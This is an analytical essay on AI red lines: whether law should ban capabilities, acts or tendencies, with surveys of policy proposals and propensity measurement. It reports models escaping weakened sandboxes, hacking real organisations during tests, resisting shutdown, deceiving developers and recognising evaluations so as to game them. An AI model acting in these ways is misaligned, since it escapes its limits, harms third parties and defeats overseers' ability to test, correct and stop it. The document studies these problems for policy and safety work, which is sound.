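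The "termination principle" comes closest to the off-switch case. It bans developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated" if people lose meaningful control of them. If a model disables its off-switch in 2 percent of attempted shutdowns, its operators can still terminate it the other 98 percent of the time, and the wording doesn't make clear whether that is enough. Probably no complex system would comply if a single failure counted as a breach, but the rule would apply to almost no systems if it covered only those that nobody can ever stop.

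The campaign also cites companies' own safety frameworks as early examples of behavioural red lines. The OpenAI commitment it quotes is also triggered by a capability, because it requires OpenAI to halt development of a model above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also separates uses from behaviours but defines behaviours differently. Its behavioural red lines cover actions that a system must not take even when they would help with a legitimate request. All nine of its examples describe conduct, such as a system copying itself, breaking into computers, physically attacking people or passing itself off as human.

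Suppose a model is able to copy itself to another server without help, but has never done so in a million ordinary sessions. It crosses the Beijing line on self-copying and the Global Call's version of it, but not the World Economic Forum group's. Even the Beijing result depends on whether "able" includes having the opportunity. A developer could argue that a model locked inside a secure server can't copy itself without human help, however skilled it is.

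According to the World Economic Forum group, an effective red line would ideally forbid well-defined, measurable behaviour that is obviously unacceptable, and would apply in every place and context. The group admits that some of its examples fall short. Whether advice about weapons is effective depends on what the user already knows, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently.

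The group expects regulators to enforce rules on uses mostly by punishing violations afterwards. For behaviours, it would add checks before release, such as a licence that depends on a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use). Regulators cannot inspect an act that has not happened yet, so if they refuse a licence because a model would probably break into computers, they are basing the decision on its tendency. When regulators enforce a ban on acts in advance, they are in practice banning a propensity, and the permitted rate is zero unless someone sets another.

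*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a background article for the Global Call published on the OECD's AI policy site, comes close to accepting this. It argues that developers should build systems that never cross a behavioural line, even when a user tells them to. Some of its examples would require a system to be unable to do something, such as carry out public surveillance, while others would require it to refuse, such as when a user asks for help with biological weapons. These requirements differ because a model that knows how to make a pathogen but refuses every request has the capability without the propensity.

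According to the article, developers of today's language models probably could not prove compliance. People search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, so a low failure rate on ordinary prompts is not enough. A model that fails once in a million random requests may fail every time for someone who has found the right wording. The article concludes that governments should keep the requirement and developers should redesign their systems until they can prove compliance. This position is consistent, but if the doubt about current models is justified, a strict behavioural line would keep most of them off the market.

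### Whether the lines are clear enough

One critic of the Global Call objected that its examples were not really red lines. The critic argued that a red line needs a recognisable trigger, after which regulators take drastic action, but most of the examples just name bad things AI might do. Models improve gradually at tasks related to self-copying, so there is no obvious point at which a ban should start, and the line on weapons may already have been crossed. The critic illustrated the problem with deliberately terrible red lines in the same style, such as a ban on any AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population. The critic also worried that the signatories thought they were endorsing quite different policies.

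The organisers replied that the call was a first step and that working out the best red lines would come next. They also argued that a threshold can be useful even if there is no natural place to set it. For example, safety rules for nuclear plants and aircraft may set a limit such as a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. Regulators could have chosen a limit ten times higher or lower, but having a limit matters more than its exact value. A technical body could set the limits for AI and update them as the science improves, so the treaty would not need to contain them.

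The reply seems right about thresholds, since speed limits are arbitrary too. It is weaker on the signatories, because people can all want red lines without agreeing on any particular one. The organisers' comparison also doesn't fit several of their own examples. The yearly chance of catastrophe, which their comparison limits, depends partly on how often a system misbehaves, but those examples forbid a capability however rarely the system uses it.

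The OECD article proposes making vague red lines more precise by having experts first agree on some behaviour that is definitely acceptable and some that is definitely not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Its test case is power seeking, which it tentatively defines as an action that gives a system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This definition is easier to test than the Beijing statement's "unduly", but it could cover an agent that rents extra computing power because its user asked it to, a case that "unduly" was presumably meant to exclude.

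The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, held in London in December 2025. It does not claim that they all agreed. Many of the dangers they described under loss of control were tendencies, such as lying to operators, avoiding shutdown and behaving differently under observation. But most of the red lines they discussed in response did not target tendencies. They considered banning models that update their own weights in real time, and denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial services.

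A ban on access is easier to check than a ban on a tendency, and it works whether or not anyone has discovered the tendency. But participants doubted that it would be enough, because a capable model might find a backdoor in its hosting environment or persuade a person to act on its behalf. Another proposal, again based on capability, would ban deploying any model shown to be able to send messages hidden in ordinary text, even if it has never used this ability to collude with another system.

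Participants named several obstacles to red lines on loss of control:

- **Arbitrary thresholds.** AI systems already help to build other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would be contentious.
- **Opaque models.** A system may behave one way in tests and pursue other goals elsewhere, and current monitoring tools might not notice.
- **National security.** Governments and companies may claim that superficial human oversight is enough, on the grounds that they must win a race with their rivals.
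- **Geopolitics.** A universal line would need the United States and China to coordinate.
- **Cheaper training.** As algorithms improve, developers can reach a dangerous capability with less computing power than a rule assumes.

The second obstacle is the most serious for a red line on propensity, because a regulator would need to know how behaviour in tests differs from behaviour elsewhere. Participants feared that red lines would remain symbolic without technical ways to verify them. They broadly preferred gradual steps, such as putting the limits into government purchasing contracts and sector rules, to waiting for an ambitious treaty.

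### Tendencies in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring. For the most advanced general-purpose models, it requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks linked to the models' advanced capabilities. A code of practice gives developers detailed guidance on how to comply, but it is voluntary (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

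Appendix 1.3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, is unusually explicit about model tendencies. It describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns" and lists ten of them:

1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values
3. a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as to manipulate or deceive
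4. a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. lawlessness
8. harmful resistance to having its goals changed, or "power-seeking"
9. colluding with other AI systems
10. failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

A separate list covers 14 capabilities, including the ability to evade human oversight. A third list covers the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and the number of its users. The drafters therefore treated a model's capabilities, tendencies and circumstances separately.

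The seventh propensity, lawlessness, is defined in the most legal terms. It means acting "without reasonable regard" to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. This resembles the standard of reasonable care in negligence law, and it doesn't require deciding whether the model intended to break the law. But the definition doesn't specify under what conditions or how often a model must act this way, so it could apply to a model that occasionally overlooks someone's copyright as well as to one that commits fraud whenever it can.

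The code treats the ten propensities only as possible sources of systemic risk and does not ban any of them. A developer must consider whether they contribute to a danger such as loss of control, then decide whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it wrote itself. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. A model that strongly resists having its goals changed could therefore still go on sale if safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. The code thus allows a developer to mask a bad disposition instead of removing it, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass.

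Developers who follow the code must test for a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, using methods that bring them out and reduce the chance that the model deceives the testers. The rules on propensities are looser when a developer wants to skip outside evaluation because its new model is no riskier than an older one. The new model's scores on capability benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, within a small margin, but for propensities the developer needs only to have no "known differences" that would foreseeably make the model materially riskier. The developer must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty, which helps, but the rule still shares a weakness with the English law on horses, because a developer that has looked less closely will know of fewer differences.

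California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers of the largest models must report within 15 days of discovering them. Three of the four require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This kind doesn't require anyone to be hurt, but the deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

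That rule covers acts, but an act matters because of the danger it reveals, much as a substantial step does under the Model Penal Code. The exclusion for tests has odd results. A developer has no incident to report if its model deceives it in 900 out of 1,000 runs of a test for deception, but may have to report a single deception during ordinary work inside the company. Unexpected deception during a test of something else, such as coding, also seems to count, because nobody designed that test to bring it out.

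The exclusion is still sensible. Without it, developers would have to file a report whenever a test produced the behaviour it was designed to elicit, and some would probably run fewer tests. The law still requires some reporting of test results. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also explain how they handle the risk that a model used internally evades oversight.

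One kind of catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A court applying this test doesn't have to decide whether a model can commit a crime. Intent still matters to some extent, because a person who takes something by honest mistake is not a thief, so the court might have to imagine what a human would have been thinking while doing what the model did.

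New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on incident reporting. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 also counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law close to California's. Neither state prohibits developers from releasing a model because of what it tends to do.

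### Treaty drafts that count computing power

Several draft treaties regulate how much computing power developers use to train a model, rather than the model's tendencies. Computing power is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest and a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP at which SB 53 begins to apply.

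Training compute is a useful proxy because more of it tends to produce a more capable model and officials can track the chips. Like the definition of an XL Bully, it is easy to check but doesn't measure temperament. Two models trained with the same number of operations may have very different tendencies. Officials would also need to revise the limits regularly as algorithms become more efficient.

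*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany a book that warns against building superintelligence, is among the strictest proposals. It would ban superintelligence, which it defines by the capability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, it would also ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. States would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new international agency in advance. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that the agency monitors. Even at full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small undeclared cluster could not break the limit quickly.

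The draft also contains a purpose test, but it does not require proof of purpose. If a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, the treaty presumes that it was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors in Iraq had to argue that the quantity of growth medium pointed to a weapons programme, whereas under this treaty the amount of training would be enough to establish purpose.

One clause of the draft still makes tendencies relevant. If monitoring of a permitted training run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency may pause the run until it considers continuing safe. The draft does not define "worrisome", so the agency would have wide discretion. Such discretion is easier to defend for a temporary pause than for a penalty.

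Scholefield and colleagues give such findings a larger role in their proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of each model above a compute threshold and of its developer's security and management. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. This would let them consider what a model tends to do without anyone having to define a forbidden tendency in general terms.

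The treaty relies on tests that, as its proposers acknowledge, cannot certify that a model is safe. They add that, in tests of dangerous capabilities, a model that can't answer questions about biology is probably no help to someone building a biological weapon, but one that answers them well is not necessarily dangerous. So a reassuring result is stronger evidence than a worrying one. Tests of propensity may have the opposite problem. If a model sabotages its off-switch in a realistic test, this is some evidence of a dangerous tendency, but a model that behaves well may only have recognised the test.

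Under both drafts, a state would break the treaty if, for example, it allowed an unauthorised training run or let a developer ignore an order to pause. A bad tendency in a model on its territory would not be a breach by itself. This resolves the problem of notice that a red line on propensity raises, because a state can know in advance what it must prevent.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called for global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits (Katanich 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*). He wanted the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to "come together around agreed red lines" (The Nightly, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence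 could pose ‘existential risk’*).

Türk did not elaborate on the risks. His spokeswoman pointed to the "dangerous agent-training behaviours" in a July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week after the speech, Türk wrote to governments and leading AI companies asking them to act urgently through international forums (AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026)). Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records that participants at a meeting on AI governance in Geneva had also pressed for agreed red lines and for duties on developers to keep their systems controllable.

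The United States and China took a smaller step after Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Such a channel is mainly for reporting events, such as an AI agent breaking into a power company. The agreement doesn't oblige either government to disclose that a model behaved badly in tests.

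Xi said during the September visit that AI must develop under human control, whereas Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). Their governments have nevertheless agreed on one red line, that humans rather than AI should control nuclear weapons. This restricts how AI is used, so neither government has to find out what the other's models are inclined to do.

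The Global Call's main demand is for an agreement that is operational by the end of December 2026, but its organisers suggest more modest diplomatic steps. They propose that by then the UN General Assembly could begin work on a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a joint statement to launch treaty talks. In early December there was no sign that governments would reach a binding agreement in time.

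## Measuring what a model tends to do

A rule against a tendency needs a way to measure it. The EU's code of practice tells developers to test for propensities but gives no scale for them. The share of test runs in which a model misbehaves is an imperfect measure because it changes with the mix of situations in the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to separate the model's tendency from the effect of the situations chosen by adapting a method that examiners use to assess people.

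### Too much and too little

The method is item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. In a standard version, the chance of a right answer is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance of a right answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it always increases with ability.

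A model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Suppose an AI agent can take $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, or a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option is best because it is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A timid agent takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1 percent chance of $500. Similarly, a model that resists every shutdown is dangerous, but one that obeys a stop command from any stranger would be unsuitable for running a hospital's servers.

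Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(right answer) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, usually between −3 and +3, and the curve is hill-shaped. The factor *A* sets its peak to 1. The sides are steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of a correct choice at each limit close to one half. For the gambling question, the limits are −3 and 1, and positive numbers mean caution. An agent at −1, halfway between the limits, always chooses correctly. With a basic slope of 1, an agent at 1 chooses correctly about half the time, and a very timid agent at 3 only about 4 percent of the time. If *u* is infinite, the falling curve is always 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability, which is the special case with no upper limit.

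Testers can't observe a model's propensity, θ, so they infer it from the model's answers. Suppose a model that may prefer red has to choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if it holds $200, only a strong one does. If three such questions have upper limits of 0, 1 and 2 and no lower limits, and the model gets only the first one wrong, its propensity is probably between 0 and 1. To get a single figure, testers use maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the value of θ that makes this pattern of answers most probable. With a slope of 1, that value is about 0.2.

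In principle, this corrects for the mix of questions. A test with more of the $101 questions would lower the model's score but should leave its θ about the same. But the method works only if the limits are right, and in this study another AI model, GPT-4.1, set them by applying a written rubric to each question.

### Four harmless traits

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on four traits, which were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). They wrote about 250 questions for each trait and kept them easy, so that a wrong answer would suggest a bias rather than a lack of skill. They tested twelve language models, including two from OpenAI and members of six other model families. Each model answered under seven system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys it),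 which ranged from strongly encouraging the trait to strongly encouraging its opposite, and once with no system prompt.

For most combinations of model and trait, the measured propensity correlated with the push at 0.9 or higher, although one model, Nemotron, barely moved on introversion. The models also differed without any push. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk, close to the reckless end of the scale, while Nemotron was almost exactly neutral.

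The researchers then tested whether propensities help predict performance on other tasks. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would get a question right, first from ratings of the 18 capabilities the question called for, and then with propensity ratings added. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding the propensity ratings raised the classifier's AUC by about 0.02 on average, from just under 0.7. On six ordinary benchmarks, the addition raised AUC by 0.019 when the classifier had not been trained on questions from that benchmark, and made no significant difference when it had.

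These gains are small. The classifier used ratings of the questions, not each model's measured θ, so the gains show only that it helps to know which questions an overconfident model will get wrong. A regulator would want to use a model's measured propensity to predict what that model will do elsewhere, which the experiment tests only indirectly.

The experiment also provides very little evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour. Prompting a model to love red affects nearly every answer about red pots, but a model might sabotage its off-switch unprompted only once in 10,000 runs, which a test of 250 multiple-choice questions would almost certainly miss. The experiment also gives a model no incentive to hide a preference for red. And a θ of 1.3 can't be converted into an expected number of incidents unless someone specifies the situations the model will face. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect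 propensities to matter more for agents working on long tasks, but they leave that to future research.

### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026 some of the same researchers released *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which extends the method to 28 propensities and 8,376 questions. The propensities include risk aversion, the need for power, personality traits, Machiavellianism and values such as tradition. Many scenarios involve high stakes. In one, an AI anaesthetist must choose between sending a surgeon the patient's heart-rate data and withholding it to preserve its own independence.

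One AI model wrote the questions, each with an intended pair of limits, and another rated them without seeing those limits. The rater matched both limits exactly on 30.5 percent of the questions and came within one level on 83.2 percent. This was an easy test, because every intended band starts at one end of the scale and stops at one of three neighbouring levels, all equally common. A rater that merely recognised the correct end and always gave the middle of the three levels would have done better on both measures, matching exactly a third of the time and coming within one level every time.

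The battery is a set of measuring tools, released without measurements of any AI system. The researchers acknowledge that there is no independent right answer to check the limits against, and that they have not yet studied agents. None of the 28 propensities is as specific as a tendency to disable an off-switch. The need for power is among the closest, but it is so broad that a high score would be weak evidence of that tendency.

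### Leaving a weakened sandbox

Developers who test for unsafe tendencies mostly report plain rates. Some of the most detailed recent results come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concern sandboxes, sealed environments that limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In November 2026 Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security (November 2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the older Mythos 5.

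Later that month, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described Anthropic's test of this kind. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives more details. Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. In each scenario, the model gets a routine maintenance task, and something outside the sandbox, such as a password file, would help it finish. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or give it permission to. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the flawed one so that nothing real is at risk. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its products.

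Siren separates reaching outside from using what is there, and counts use without reasonable authorisation as misaligned. The choice of what to count greatly affects the newest models' results. The middle row of this table comes from results that Help Net Security reported, so its scenarios may not be exactly the same.

| What the testers count | Newest Claude models |
|---|---|
| Reaching outside the sandbox, or trying to | 21–32% |
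| Using credentials or files from outside | 3.1–3.3% |
| Using outside resources without reasonable authorisation | 0.6–1.6% |

On the strictest count, Mythos 5 scored 25.8 percent and its successor, Mythos 5.1, scored 12.7 percent, a large improvement. Anthropic has not established the cause, although its researchers think training on boundaries probably helped. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the improvement as a lower tendency to escape. That fairly summarizes the lower rows, but the newest models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

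Mythos 5 also shows that a model can have a serious specific problem despite a reassuring general assessment. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, an automated audit rated its misaligned behaviour as low and similar to an earlier model's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then gave it a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21 percent). With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. The June audit may still have been right, because an average over many kinds of situation can be low even if the model behaves badly in one of them.

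### The same request in different words

A model may refuse a harmful request in one form and help with it in another. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, put 1,188 questions from 19 public safety benchmarks to 18 models. They varied the wording, tone and framing of each question, asked the models to reconsider, and embedded the request in an invented workplace with documents, earlier messages and pressure to get a task done. They then scored each model by its average over all the versions and by its worst answer to each question. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages.

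Part of that drop would occur even if wording had no effect. A model that gives an unsafe answer 10 percent of the time, at random, however the question is worded, has an average safety score of 90 out of 100. If it answers five versions of each question, the chance that all five answers are safe is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, so its worst-case score is 59, which is 31 points lower. Rewriting can also change a question's substance. A human checker judged that 83 percent of the sampled rewrites tested the same harm as the original. To show that the wording matters, testers would have to repeat each version many times and find that some versions reliably produce more unsafe answers.

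Siren provides clearer evidence that instructions matter. When the system prompt described the sandbox, set out its rules and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, the models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2 percent or lower. Adding a tool for reporting security holes and an automatic check on each command reduced misaligned use to zero for five models and 0.1 percent for Mythos 5. A customer who writes a careless system prompt may therefore be running a model with a much worse tendency than the published results show.

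### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness has become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

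A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often models act on it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that this happened in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

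The complaint seems fair, because suspicion can raise or lower the measured rate, and testers can't correct for it without knowing which. Comparing runs with and without suspicion won't show this, since the model is more likely to be suspicious when the scenario is implausible or the temptation is blatant. A better experiment would be to rerun the same scenario with the model's internal signs of suspicion dampened. The dampening might alter something else in the model, so testers would also need to check that it doesn't cause misbehaviour by itself.

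### Training for the test

The easiest way to fix a bad test result is to train the model on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), and it improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Other methods carried over better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training material looked very different from the test.

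A falling test score could mean that a developer has removed a tendency, or only that the model has learned what to do in one kind of scenario. A regulator can't tell which from the score alone. Testers are more likely to find out if they keep some scenarios hidden from the developer, and if these differ from the published ones in more than their wording.

Standard benchmarks contain few or no questions about many of the tendencies that worry regulators. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks under the capabilities and propensities on the EU's list. More than 100,000 questions were about the tendency to hallucinate and about 56,000 concerned discriminatory bias. Only 15 concerned power-seeking or resistance to having goals changed, and none concerned collusion or conflict between AI systems.

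Even the large question counts overstate how much the benchmarks test these tendencies. Most of the hallucination questions come from a general-knowledge exam on which any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, although the model may just not know the answer. Many of the 813 misalignment questions test whether the model knows ethical theories from philosophy courses, and a model could answer all of those correctly and still sabotage its off-switch. But the survey covers general benchmarks, so it doesn't show that nobody tests for power-seeking. Siren, for instance, is closer to what a red line would need than any of the six.

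### Whether a model has a character to measure

Some critics think that talk of a model's propensities misunderstands what a model is. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that words such as "values" and "trust" bring assumptions about people into AI governance. Over a lifetime, a person develops a character that carries over into unfamiliar situations. An AI agent in use has fixed parameters and no such history, and its dispositions depend on its prompt. Any consistency in its behavior, they say, reflects stable operating conditions within the range of its training and doesn't predict what it will do in new or hostile conditions.

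This objection is strong against any rule about "power-seeking" or "dishonest" models, since such a rule assumes a trait that holds across many situations, but much weaker against a rule about a narrow conditional tendency. An evaluator can report that a model edits its stop script in 60 out of 100 runs under stated conditions without claiming anything about its character. American courts similarly admit evidence of a person's habits but generally not of their character. Lasser-Chere and colleagues themselves accept that inferring from past behaviour is entirely legitimate for software, and that reliability engineers have always done it.

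Their claim that consistency predicts nothing in new conditions is probably too strong. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over to very different situations, and propensity ratings gave the classifier its clearest gain on unseen benchmarks. But neither result would justify much confidence about a new kind of emergency, and the history of Mythos 5 is a reason not to assume that good behaviour in one setting will extend to another. The objection doesn't affect the narrow claim, which covers only tested conditions. Regulators who relied on it would have to list the conditions that matter, and they may well leave out an important one.

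### What 3,000 clean runs leave open

Suppose a tester runs a model 3,000 times under the stated conditions and it never sabotages the off-switch. The best single estimate of its sabotage rate is zero, but a low rate could easily have produced the same result. If the model sabotages the switch with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no sabotage in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians approximate that rate as 3/*n*, called the rule of three, which is about 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 runs.

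If the model carries out ten million runs a day under the same conditions, a rate of 1 in 1,000 allows up to 10,000 acts of sabotage daily, even though that rate may sound acceptable for one agent. To show with the same confidence that the model would average no more than one act a day, the tester would need about 30 million runs without sabotage.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If all 3,000 repeat one scenario, they provide almost no evidence about other scenarios. Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence further. If the model suspects a test in 96 percent of the runs, and its behaviour in those runs doesn't predict how it behaves when it suspects nothing, only 120 runs are informative. The plausible rate then rises to about 2.5 percent, or 250,000 incidents a day.

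Records of ordinary use come closer to providing the numbers required. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1, all aimed at finishing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored. If the model gave ten million responses a day, nearly 1,000 of them could still include such an action.

But a large number of records is useful only if the model had a chance to misbehave in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The company first examined about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. After a fourth came to light, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.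 Three in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is lower because most of the transcripts in the larger set gave the models no opportunity to break in, not because the models were safer.

Testers can compensate for having too few runs by making the temptation stronger, as Siren does, so that a tendency shows up in hundreds of runs rather than millions. They also need to know how often a similar temptation arises in ordinary use. If it arises once in 100,000 runs and a model acts on it 3.1 percent of the time, ten million runs a day will produce about three incidents, compared with about 310 if it arises once in 1,000 runs. Testers have to monitor real use to measure that frequency, and AISI's pre-release tests suggest that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

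## Writing a red line around propensity

A rule about AI systems that resist being shut down would apply to models already in use. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and ran 63,000 such tests on seven models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 11.7 percent of tests on one set of tasks, and every model failed at least once. A prohibition could take three forms, drafted here only as illustrations. No government or campaign has proposed them.

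1. Ban on the act: No one may continue to operate an AI system that has prevented, delayed or reversed a shutdown ordered by an authorised person.
2. Ban on the capability: No one may release or operate an AI system that is able to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown.
3. Ban on the propensity: No one may release or operate an AI system that, under listed conditions, prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown more often than a stated limit.

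Most existing proposals are closer to the second form. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes current AI thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate is mostly about having developers show before release that a model lacks some dangerous capability. Anyone who prefers the third form has to explain why the two simpler forms are not enough.

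### Why forbid a tendency

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A system that resists shutdown at the wrong moment could do irreversible harm.
2. A ban on the act applies only after a system has resisted, which may be too late.
3. A ban on the capability applies in time, but it also removes useful systems that would never resist.
4. Testers can estimate before release how often a system will resist.
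5. A ban on the propensity can therefore apply in time and spare most of the useful systems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the first premise. It accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this shows that future systems will resist when doing so would be catastrophic. It also interprets most of the results for twelve models in one well-known experiment as evidence against widespread resistance. These are good reasons not to predict a disaster, but the premise is only that irreversible harm could happen, and a small chance of it may justify a rule that imposes little burden.

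Minor incidents would give enough warning to undermine the second premise only if systems resist in trivial cases before they resist in serious ones. A developer could then withdraw a coding agent that ignored a stop command before anything worse happened. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in scenarios where a simulated person leaves the agent to carry out a decision about itself. In one group of scenarios, agents resisted and blocked the outcome the person needed in 24 percent of runs when the decision meant permanent deletion, and in 12 percent when it meant only a restriction. A model might therefore accept every routine interruption and first resist when its operator tries to retire it for good.

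The third premise seems the strongest. An agent that repairs servers can edit a stop script because editing scripts is its job, so a capability ban would cover almost any good coding agent. Capabilities are not easy to measure either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

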